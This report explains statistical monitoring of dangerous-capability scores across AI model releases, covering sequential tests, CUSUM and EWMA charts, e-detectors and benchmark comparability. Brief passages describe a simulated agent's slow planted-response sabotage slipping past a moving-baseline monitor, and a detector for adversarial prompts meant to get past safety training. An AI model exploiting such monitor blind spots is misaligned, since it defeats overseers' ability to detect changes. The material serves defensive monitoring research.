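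Limiting the number of wrongly cleared releases would guard against missed capability gains. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) proposed limits on the number of bad approvals over time for repeated updates to medical software. In its simulations, simpler approval policies often led to biocreep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates. An AI developer that clears a release only after ruling out a gain larger than its margin could divide a 5% chance of wrong clearance among 23 releases. In the 500-task comparison, this would raise the upper bound on the gain from 6.2 points to 8.5, so more releases would need further testing.

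Dividing a budget limits errors but does not combine the evidence from successive releases, which is the purpose of CUSUM charts.

### Dependent tasks and biased order

Sequential tests are more sensitive than fixed-size tests to the order in which results arrive. Wald's test also assumes that each discordant task is independent evidence. If tasks come in groups of ten about the same piece of software, and all ten always favour the same model, two consecutive groups can push the total past the upper limit. When the models are unchanged, this happens at least 25% of the time, the chance of two heads in two coin tosses, although the intended false-alarm rate is 5%.

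Shuffling the tasks spreads out related ones but leaves their results dependent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read financial charts, therefore bases its e-values on independent blocks of questions rather than single questions. A developer could likewise treat each group of related tasks as one result. Repeated attempts at the same task also belong in one group, so rerunning tasks does not provide the extra independent tasks needed to settle an inconclusive test.

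If tasks are sorted from easy to hard, the test may stop without an alarm before reaching the hard ones, where a new dangerous ability would appear. Pilditch's tool requires a random order for this reason, but Inspect, the evaluation software it works with, does not shuffle tasks by default.

Running cheap tasks first is also risky. Huang tried this on tau-bench with a quarter of the tasks, which accounted for 11.5% of the cost. The selection never had the required mix of tasks. It missed a real lead of more than 5 points in four of five comparisons, and it missed both leads of more than 10 points.

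Results from a shuffled evaluation can still arrive in a biased order if many tasks run in parallel and the developer analyses them as they come in. Short tasks finish first, so early results are weak evidence about performance on long tasks. If the baseline gives up quickly when it fails and the new release keeps trying until the time limit, the new release's wins will arrive before its losses and may cause a false alarm. If the behaviours are reversed, early losses may end the test before the wins arrive.

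The developer can prevent this by putting the tasks in a random order before the run and analysing results strictly in that order, even if it has to wait for a slow task. It can still run tasks in parallel, in batches that each include every category. Waiting for one batch to finish before starting the next takes longer than running everything at once, so a sequential test may reduce computing costs without finishing sooner.

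## CUSUM charts: adding up evidence across releases

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart carries evidence over from one release to the next. A single score slightly above the baseline means little, but if several releases in a row score slightly above it, the sum of those differences can pass a limit that none of them would reach alone. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for checking factory output. It is now common in industry and has its own international standard, part of ISO's *Control charts*.

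### Page's recursion

The developer keeps a running total *S* and updates it at every release:

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *z*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*)

- *t* is the number of the release, counted from the baseline, and *S*<sub>0</sub> is zero.
- *z*<sub>*t*</sub> is the release's score minus the baseline's average score, divided by the run-to-run standard deviation.
- *k*, the reference value, is an allowance subtracted each time so that noise alone does not build up.
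- *h* is the limit. The chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds it.

Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative. Without this floor, a few releases that scored below the baseline would create a deficit that later gains would have to offset before they could cause an alarm.

In the ten-release example, the baseline averages 50%, the standard deviation is 1.5 points and each release adds one point. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, and ignoring noise, the chart develops as follows:

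| Release | Score | *z* | *z* − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 52% | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 53% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 54% | 2.67 | 2.17 | 4.67 |

The alarm comes at the fourth release, six points below the capability threshold. Noise can make it come earlier or later, but the chance of an alarm is roughly 73% by the fourth release and 97% by the fifth. Comparing each release only with its predecessor had a 28% chance of flagging nothing in all ten releases.

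### The link to likelihood ratios

The CUSUM is closely related to Wald's sequential test, which can compare the hypothesis of no gain with that of a lasting gain of *δ* standard deviations. If scores vary normally around their average, each release adds *δ*(*z* − *δ*/2) to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. When *k* is *δ*/2, this is *δ* times the CUSUM's step. With *k* = 0.5, *δ* is 1 and the two are equal, so *S* = 4 means that the scores since the last reset are about 55 times as probable under a lasting 1.5-point gain as under no gain.

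Wald's test stops when the total falls far enough to favour no change. A CUSUM chart instead starts again from zero, because a model that has not improved yet may improve in the next release.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed judging such rules by their average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the scores least favourable to detecting it. The best rule has the shortest such delay among all rules that go at least a given average time without a false alarm. Lorden proved that Page's rule comes close to this optimum when false alarms have to be very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the rule is exactly optimal.

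Both results concern a single sudden change between two known distributions, so they don't show that the CUSUM is the best rule for a model that keeps improving, like the one in the example.

### Choosing *k* and *h*

The usual choice for *k* is half the gain the developer most wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a smaller *k* suits small gains but makes the chart slower to react to large ones.

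The limit *h* then sets the average run length, the average number of releases until an alarm, which should be long if nothing has changed and short after a real gain. The CUSUM figures below come from tables published by the statistical software company SAS for charts that detect only increases, with *k* = 0.5. The last column is for a rule that flags any single score more than three standard deviations above the baseline. A run length of 1 means the alarm comes at the first release with the gain.

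| Lasting gain over the baseline | CUSUM, *h* = 2 | CUSUM, *h* = 4 | CUSUM, *h* = 5 | Three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 39 | 335 | 931 | 741 |
| 0.75 points | 10.0 | 26.7 | 38.0 | 161 |
| 1.5 points | 4.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 3 points | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 4.5 points | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Factories can take measurements every few minutes, but a developer has only a dozen or so releases a year to measure. OpenAI's Sol models, for example, have come out at a rate of about 14 a year. At that rate, a chart with *h* = 4 would give a false alarm about once every 24 years, but would take seven months on average to detect a lasting gain of 1.5 points.

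With *h* = 2, on average, detection takes about four months and a false alarm occurs about once every three years. In the ten-release example, the alarm would come at the third release. This setting is probably better for dangerous capabilities, where a false alarm does less harm than a late detection. However, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is still roughly 30%.

The developer can't easily get more releases, but it can test each one several times. Averaging four runs per release halves the standard deviation to 0.75 points. The example chart with *h* = 4 then raises its alarm at the third release instead of the fourth. With nine runs per release, it raises the alarm at the second.

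### Single-release limits and weighted averages

Walter Shewhart introduced the classic control chart, which uses the three-sigma limit. In the example the limit is 54.5%, so without noise the alarm comes at the fifth release, one later than with the CUSUM. With noise, the alarm takes an average of about 4.4 releases with the three-sigma limit and 4.0 with the CUSUM.

Even this small advantage for the CUSUM comes from allowing more false alarms. If the developer lowers the single-release limit to 2.75 standard deviations, or 54.1%, both methods have the same average time to a false alarm, and both detect the climb after about four releases. Because the score keeps rising, a single release soon exceeds the limit. For gains of half a point per release, the CUSUM takes about six releases and the lowered limit just under seven.

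The CUSUM does much better than the matched limit when a small gain appears and then stays the same size: it detects a gain of 1.5 points after 8.4 releases on average, compared with about 25 for the matched limit. For capabilities that keep growing, most of the benefit in the example comes from the fixed baseline, which both methods use. Accumulating evidence matters more if the baseline is so close to the threshold that a gain of one or two points would cross it.

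The single-release limit is better at catching large jumps. A CUSUM with *h* = 4 raises an alarm at the first release only if the score is at least 6.75 points above the baseline, whereas the three-sigma limit raises one at 4.5 points. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often run both charts together for this reason.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a compromise between them. It gives the newest score a fixed weight *λ* and the previous average the rest:

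average<sub>*t*</sub> = *λ* × score<sub>*t*</sub> + (1 − *λ*) × average<sub>*t*−1</sub>

With *λ* = 0.2 and the chapter's usual limits, the EWMA in the example is 51.05% at the third release, below its limit of 51.26%, and 51.64% at the fourth, above its limit of 51.34%. An EWMA with these settings performs almost the same as a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. Each takes about 10.4 releases to detect a gain of one standard deviation, with 465 releases between false alarms when both charts are set to detect losses as well as gains.

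### Chained and direct comparisons

Some developers may have only comparisons between successive releases, and it is tempting to add those up. If each release has one stored score, the sum of ten successive differences is

(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>) + (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*x*<sub>10</sub> − *x*<sub>9</sub>) = *x*<sub>10</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>

Adding up the score changes from one release to the next cancels every score in between, leaving the current score minus the baseline. The sum adds no information to a direct comparison, but it does no harm if the test has stayed the same. Both have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

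The scores do not cancel if the developer runs both models afresh for each comparison, as in the original example, because each release then has two separate scores, one as the new model and one as the predecessor. The noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after ten steps the standard deviation is 2.1 × √10, or about 6.7 points. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the ten-point gain only 44% of the time, compared with 99.9% for one direct comparison.

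The chain also uses computing time inefficiently. It takes 20 runs, and if the developer instead ran the baseline and the latest release ten times each, the standard deviation would be only 0.67 points.

A CUSUM of successive differences can also miss a slow climb. Each one-point gain is only 0.47 standard deviations of the difference between two runs, which is below the allowance of 0.5, so without noise *S* would stay at zero however many releases followed. To detect the climb, the chart has to plot each release's difference from the baseline.

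Proposals for monitoring updates often measure the change from one version to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares each generation with the one before in its audit of open-weight chat models. *RADE* (2026) recommends running consecutive versions on a fixed set of test requests and estimating the share for which they choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. This can reveal a silent change in policy, but a developer can't add the shares across releases to get the total change, because a request that switches to refusal and back counts twice despite no net change.

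### An uncertain baseline

The chart described so far assumes that the developer knows the baseline's true average. If the developer has only an estimate, the same estimation error enters every later *z*, and the CUSUM accumulates it.

Suppose the developer ran the baseline once and the score was 1.5 points too low. Every unchanged release would then appear to have gained one standard deviation, and the chart with *h* = 4 would give a false alarm after 8.4 releases on average instead of 335.

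Even with 16 baseline runs, the baseline average has a standard error of 0.375 points, a quarter of the run-to-run standard deviation. If the average is too low by that much, the time to a false alarm falls from 335 releases to 77. If it is too high by that much, detecting a 1.5-point gain takes 13.3 releases instead of 8.4.

The standard deviation is uncertain too. If the estimate is too small, deviations look too large and false alarms become more frequent. The textbook chapter describes a correction by Gandy and Kvaløy, who simulate repetitions of the baseline data to find a limit that has a 90% probability of giving at least the intended time to a false alarm. In an example with 100 baseline measurements, this widened the limits of an EWMA chart by about 15%.

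A developer could instead rerun the baseline alongside every release. The baseline's error would then differ each time and partly average out. But the difference between two single runs is noisier, so the alarm in the ten-release example would come at the fifth release instead of the fourth. Averaging all the baseline runs so far would reduce this noise, as long as test conditions have not shifted.

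*Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual design problem for cases where the starting level is uncertain. It first fixes an acceptable detection delay for a given change, then minimises false alarms. This order suits dangerous capabilities because a developer can more easily say after how many releases detection would be too late than how many years should pass between false alarms.

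### When the model is expected to improve

Factory managers usually want a process to stay the same, but AI developers release updates to improve their models. A chart that treats no change as normal will therefore eventually raise an alarm even if everything goes to plan. If the developer takes such an alarm to mean that something went wrong, it may start ignoring the chart.

One response is to let the baseline move with recent results. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this on simulated groups of AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. Five agents shared a pool of 50 questions, 40 with fixed answers and ten whose answers changed over time, and a single number summarised the group's behaviour at each step. A chart with a baseline from an early period kept raising alarms as the agents learned new answers, while one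 with a baseline from the latest 200 steps largely avoided this.

They then made one agent start giving a planted response to the other agents' questions, up to 75% of the time. The moving chart clearly detected the switch when it happened over 10 steps. When the switch took 800 steps, the limits moved along with the behaviour and the chart mostly missed it, although the other agents ended up less accurate than after the fast switch.

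Helm and colleagues proved that once a lasting change fills the whole reference period, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. A CUSUM has the same problem, because each step becomes too small to exceed the allowance. If a developer compares each release with the average of the previous five, a gain of 0.25 points per release (in the ten-release example's units) would never build up on the chart, even though 40 such releases would raise the score by ten points.

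Helm and colleagues see a trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow sabotage. The choice is easier for dangerous capabilities, because a gain brings the model closer to the threshold whether or not the developer intended it. The chart should therefore flag the gain, and the baseline should stay fixed until the next full evaluation.

Charting only progress beyond the expected pace would have the same flaw as a moving baseline. If the developer expected one point per release, *S* would stay near zero while the model passed 60%. Such a chart can show that progress has sped up, but not how close the model is to the threshold.

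The developer can better allow for some progress by measuring deviations from a fixed level above the baseline, which then works much like an alert level. If the developer uses 53% instead of 50%, the first three releases in the example add nothing to the chart's total, and the alarm comes at the seventh release, which scores 57%.

### Many charts at once

A developer with four grades of model and five tests for each would need 20 charts. If the charts are independent and each gives a false alarm once every 335 releases on average, one of the 20 will give a false alarm about every 17 rounds of releases, or every 14 months at the pace of the Sol models.

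The developer can compensate by raising the limit. At *h* = 7, each chart has about 7,000 releases between false alarms, so all 20 together again have about 350. The higher limit delays the alarm for steady growth in the example by only one release, from the fourth to the fifth. But a small gain that does not grow takes much longer to detect. For a lasting gain of 1.5 points, detection would take about 14 releases instead of 8.4.

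One additional chart of the average score across tests would detect broad gains sooner, but it could not replace the separate charts.

### E-detectors

The run lengths in the table assume normally distributed scores with a known spread. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) introduces a method that needs neither assumption and builds on the e-values used in sequential tests.

Suppose a gambler puts one new dollar into a fair game at every release and leaves all earlier winnings in the game. If the models have not improved, the gambler's expected total is never more than the number of dollars put in. The developer raises an alarm when the total reaches 335 dollars. The gambler must on average have put in at least 335 dollars by then, at one dollar per release, so the average number of releases before a false alarm is at least 335. Any other limit gives the same guarantee, with that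 limit in place of 335.

The total *M* follows a recursion similar to Page's:

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *L*<sub>*t*</sub> × (*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 1)

Here *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the factor by which the bets at release *t* multiply the stake. A CUSUM version replaces *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 1 with the larger of *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> and 1, so it follows only the most successful starting point. Shin and colleagues recommend the version that adds up all the bets, because it always raises an alarm at least as early with the same limit.

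In the earlier 500-task comparison, with its 55 wins and 40 losses, a gambler who staked 20% of the current sum on each discordant task would have multiplied it by 3.0. If five releases in a row had the same result against fresh runs of the baseline, *M* would be 3, 12, 39, 121 and 368. The alarm would come at the fifth release, although none of the five comparisons was significant by itself.

The normal state can also be a range, such as "the average is at most 53%". Shin and colleagues demonstrated this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point differences. They defined normal as an average of at most −1 per game and looked for a rise above +1. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, and required an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined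 the team.

E-detectors also help with multiple charts, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. A developer could average the totals from 20 tests and compare the result with a single limit, even if the tests' results are correlated. But one test's total would have to reach 20 times the limit to trigger an alarm on its own.

The weaker assumptions make detection slower. Even with normally distributed scores and the best bets for a 1.5-point gain, *M* would be 244 at the fourth release in the ten-release example, short of the 335 needed for an alarm. The ordinary CUSUM with the same average time to a false alarm has already raised an alarm by then. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown, which would help with an uncertain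 baseline.

### What to reset after an alarm

An alarm means that scores have probably risen. The developer then needs a full evaluation to determine whether the model has reached the capability threshold. If the model is still below the threshold, that release becomes the new baseline, and the developer measures its average score with repeated runs and restarts *S* from zero.

Moving the baseline without a full evaluation would make the chart much less useful. In the example, alarms would come at the fourth, eighth and twelfth releases, and the model would pass 60% between the eighth and the twelfth. If the developer reset *S* to zero but left the baseline at 50%, the second alarm would come at the sixth release instead of the eighth.

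After a reset, the developer can make the chart more sensitive by starting *S* at *h*/2 instead of zero. The textbook chapter gives the example of a chart with *h* = 5 that looked for changes in both directions. This head start cut the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation gain from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm fell only from 465 to 430. Engineers use the head start after a repair, in case the repair did not work. For an AI developer, it would make the most sense when the full evaluation put the model just below the threshold.

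The chart can also show where the change began. The usual estimate is the first release after *S* was last at zero, which in the example is release 1, the correct answer. The standard formula for the new level is less useful here because it gives 52.5%, the average of releases 1 to 4, while the current model is already at 54%.

### Control charts on language models so far

No AI developer is publicly known to track dangerous-capability scores across its releases with a CUSUM or any other control chart. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed models need this kind of monitoring, including for shifts after updates, and suggests that an alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The paper doesn't test this proposal in an experiment or give an example from a company.

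The working examples monitor much shorter processes than a series of releases. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies Page's recursion to the tokens of a single prompt to detect text that attackers add to get past a model's safety training. Such text tends to make the model less certain about what comes next, and the CUSUM adds up this uncertainty token by token. On one Llama 2 model, 79.6% of the alarms fell inside the added text, compared with 17% to 46% for an older method.

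Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, used a similar total to detect when a small model's reasoning had become repetitive, then made the model go back and try again. This raised its score on one set of mathematics problems from 54.7% to 56.4%, but did not help on a harder set. They warn that their alarm limit does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, because it uses overlapping stretches of text, which are not independent.

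Commercial monitoring tools mostly use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Population Stability Index instead of CUSUM charts, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026). Both measure how much two sets of results differ, but they don't add up evidence over time unless the user builds that in.

Outside researchers who want to chart a company's models also have to know when a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that updates to models offered over the internet go largely unmonitored, because existing checks cost too much to repeat regularly. The paper's test requests a single token and compares the probabilities the model assigns with those from earlier requests. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The test doesn't show whether the model has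 become more capable, but an outside tester could use it to decide when to run the full set of tasks and add a new point to the chart.

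## Keeping scores comparable across many releases

A chart of scores across releases shows how the model has changed only if the test has stayed the same, and tests rarely go unchanged over a dozen releases. Developers replace scaffolds, repair tasks, switch to newer AI graders and raise the limits on how long a model may work. In the ten-release example, a test change that adds 4 points to every score would trigger a CUSUM alarm at the second release after it, even if no model had improved. A change that subtracts 4 points is more dangerous because it delays the alarm. If it came just after the baseline run, the alarm would move from the fourth release to the eighth, when the model would score 58% on the original test, just below the 60% threshold.

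### What moves a score besides the model

Changing the harness, the layer that connects a model to a test, can greatly change the model's score. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 63 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99 with a new adapter. Either score can be charted, but they don't belong on the same chart because they aren't comparable.

Limits on time or tokens change the gap between models as well as their individual scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A 40-minute limit would probably widen that 7-point gap, because Sol would run out of time on some tasks.

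Fixing broken tasks usually raises scores. If 12 of a test's 89 tasks have become unsolvable, fixing them adds 6.7 percentage points to the score of a model that can solve six of them, even though the model hasn't changed. Mistakes in a test's set-up can also go unnoticed for weeks. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

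A new AI grader can shift scores, since two graders often disagree about the same answer. If a test counts refusals as failures, a stricter safety filter also looks like a loss of ability. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-6 Astra by removing the production safeguards for ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

### Saturation

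A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that further gains barely show. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so no later model can score higher. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Once a test is saturated, its scores stay flat whether or not the model is still improving. The developer therefore needs a harder test before the old one saturates. ExploitGym could work for now, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 42.4% of it. But the developer can't simply add a score of 42.4% on a new test to a series that ended at 100% on an old one.

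### Rerunning old models

The usual way to make scores comparable is anchoring, in which the developer keeps a fixed set of tasks and reruns old models whenever anything about the test changes. If the baseline model scored 50% on the old version of the test and scores 54% on the new one, a release that scores 57% on the new version has gained 3 points, not 7.

OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests around the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated tests to the card. These tests measure behaviour, not capability.

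Rerunning an old model gives a fixed baseline only if the model hasn't changed. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI notes that the scores of earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Such scores are useful for comparing current products, but in a chart of scores across releases they would make the baseline shift. To keep it fixed, the developer has to store the exact weights that went through the full evaluation.

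A developer that can no longer run the baseline can link the two versions of the test by running a more recent release on both. But each link adds error. With four runs on each version and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimated effect of changing versions has a standard error of 1.1 points. After four such changes, the accumulated standard error is 2.1 points, the same as when comparing two single runs.

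Anchor tasks also become less reliable over time. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models' training data probably includes many common benchmarks, so a model may have seen the answers. A developer could keep some of its anchor tasks in reserve and use them only occasionally. If scores on the regularly used tasks have risen much more than scores on the reserved ones, the model has probably learned those particular tasks.

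The hardest choice is whether to freeze the scaffold. A frozen scaffold keeps scores comparable but may miss abilities that depend on newer tools. Epoch AI suggests this as one reason it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, unlike on its other measures. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. A developer can avoid the choice by keeping two series, one with the frozen scaffold and one with the best available, and rerunning the baseline in the second series whenever its scaffold improves.

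### Placing different tests on one scale

Item response theory, which comes from psychological and educational testing, makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. In the version that Epoch AI used for an index of mathematics ability, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

*P* = σ(*a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

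- *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's ability.
- *b*<sub>*j*</sub> is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success.
- *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the results together. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so someone has to choose them, for example by giving one reference question a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

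The same formula works for whole tests. In this example, both tests have a discrimination of 1, and test A has a difficulty of 0. The developer gave test A to the baseline, gave both tests to a later release, and then stopped using test A.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62% | not run | 0.5 |
| Linking release | 82% | 27% | 1.5 |
| Newest release | not run | 50% | 2.5 |

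The linking release's 82% on test A gives it an ability of 1.5. It scored 27% on test B, which gives that test a difficulty of 2.5. The newest release solves half of test B, so its ability is also 2.5. Its raw score is 12 points below the baseline's, but it is much more capable, and its expected score on test A is 92%.

The result depends heavily on the linking release. If its score on test B were 2 points too low by chance, test B would seem 0.1 units harder than it is, and every later model would be rated 0.1 units too high. Running several old releases on both tests reduces this error.

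The formula also shows why gains are harder to detect as a test saturates. A gain of half a unit in ability raises a model's score from 50% to 62% on a test that matches its ability, but adds only 0.7 points on a test where it already scores 98.2%. With 500 tasks, the first increase is more than five standard errors and the second is barely more than one. A score of 100% is consistent with any sufficiently high ability, so on its own it sets only a minimum. The developer should link the old and new tests while models still score well below the maximum on the old one and well above zero on the new one.

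### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies this method to public benchmarks. Its index builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The paper included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI ran some tests itself under consistent conditions and took other scores from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

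The fit uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, not its results on individual questions, because many benchmarks publish only overall scores. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight without adding evidence. A developer with its own task-level results doesn't have this problem.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The table shows two series of closely spaced releases, taken from data Epoch AI published with an analysis of the trend up to December 2025.

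| Model | Release date | Index | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 9 April 2025 | 144.0 | 141.1–146.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May version) | 6 May 2025 | 142.5 | 137.7–145.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 17 June 2025 | 146.2 | 143.7–149.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 150.3 | 148.8–152.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |

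The intervals are far too wide to judge a single minor release. They overlap within each series, and the intervals for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both include GPT-5's score. Epoch AI measured a pace of 15.5 points a year after April 2024. At that pace, a developer that released a model every 16 days would gain about 0.7 points per release.

Refitting the index can change a model's score by more than that. GPT-5 nano at high reasoning effort scores 139.8 in the same data but 138.8 in a dataset Epoch AI published to help people interpret the index. A developer that keeps such an index should therefore recalculate the baseline and the newest release in the same fit and never compare a new score with a previously published one.

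The index is better suited to long trends. Epoch AI took the highest score reached at each point in time, which left 17 record-setting models between December 2021 and December 2025. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. In the best fit, growth nearly doubled on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

The size of the increase in pace is uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data and repeated the fit, 90% of the estimates lay between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier pace, with the break anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on how strongly the comparison penalised the extra line. The scores of models from before 2023 are especially uncertain, and Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve in this analysis. It later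 analysed reasoning models separately and estimated a pace of 14 points a year for them and 6 for other models.

If the pace did double, running full evaluations on a fixed schedule gives less protection than it used to, because nearly 8 points of progress now accumulate in six months between evaluations, compared with about 4 before the break.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic use the index

OpenAI has its own version, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the GPT-6.2 system card, discusses the index directly after the tests for AI self-improvement. This placement suggests that OpenAI uses it as evidence about the overall pace of AI progress rather than any one kind of misuse. A general index fits that purpose because its trend would get steeper if AI systems started to speed up AI research.

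*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes Anthropic's internal version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Anthropic combines this data with Epoch AI's public dataset, but few results connect the two, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes.

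*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a similar method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected when the pace of progress doubled within two to three months, or about four to six releases at one every 16 days. But when the pace had not changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho, Denain and their co-authors recommend using it only as a prompt for closer investigation. Anthropic's larger dataset may produce fewer false alarms. Even a reliable version would detect an acceleration only after several faster releases, so a developer couldn't use it to determine whether the model it is about to release has crossed a threshold.

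### Whether a general index can stand in for a specific danger

There is a good case for using one number, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *A Rosetta Stone*, a single ability estimate for each model explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did.

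The remaining variation matters more for dangerous capabilities because they are specific. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164.

A small change in the overall index can hide an important change in a specific capability, such as cybersecurity. In Lee's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol has an index of 162, 4 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which is about three months of progress at the recent pace. Yet GPT-6 Astra could solve AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and OpenAI raised its cybersecurity rating from below Critical to Critical.

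At the next update, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement, but Mowshowitz notes that its results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. A general index that rose with the model's research ability would have suggested a gain in biology that those tests did not show.

The benchmarks in such an index also favour work that software can check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easier to train models. Practical laboratory skill is much harder to check, so it may not have improved at the same pace. Even in office work, a high index score does not guarantee good results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard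 for an employee.

A clear rise in a general index is therefore a good reason to run a full evaluation, though a flat index is not enough reason to skip one. A developer could instead build a separate scale for each danger, using its own cybersecurity or biology tests. This requires scores from enough models on several of the same tests. An outside group may struggle to collect these scores, but a developer can produce them by rerunning the tests on its old releases.

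### Changes that nobody announced

For outside testers, an unannounced change in the middle of a test series can spoil the comparison.

Dima and colleagues look for such changes in the model's writing. They had each of five older OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets. They measured features of each text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions from two models. Simple features were enough to tell the models apart. But the models ranged from one of the weakest in the GPT-3 family to a version of GPT-3.5, and most minor releases differ much less than that. The token-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues is more sensitive, but it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

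A change in writing style or refusals does not show whether a model has become more capable. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by experts. The two scores are the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmless or borderline prompts that it answers.

| Model | Score | Earlier | Later |
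|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October 2026) | 56.7% (5 November 2026) |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October 2026) | about 80% (early November 2026) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |

The Gemini result comes from reruns SecureBio did while writing its original paper. Most other models' results stayed steady across the October and November runs. SecureBio traced the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks by the service around each model, not to the model's own answers. For Opus 5.5, the timing fits Anthropic's statement that it had been reducing false alarms from its safety filters.

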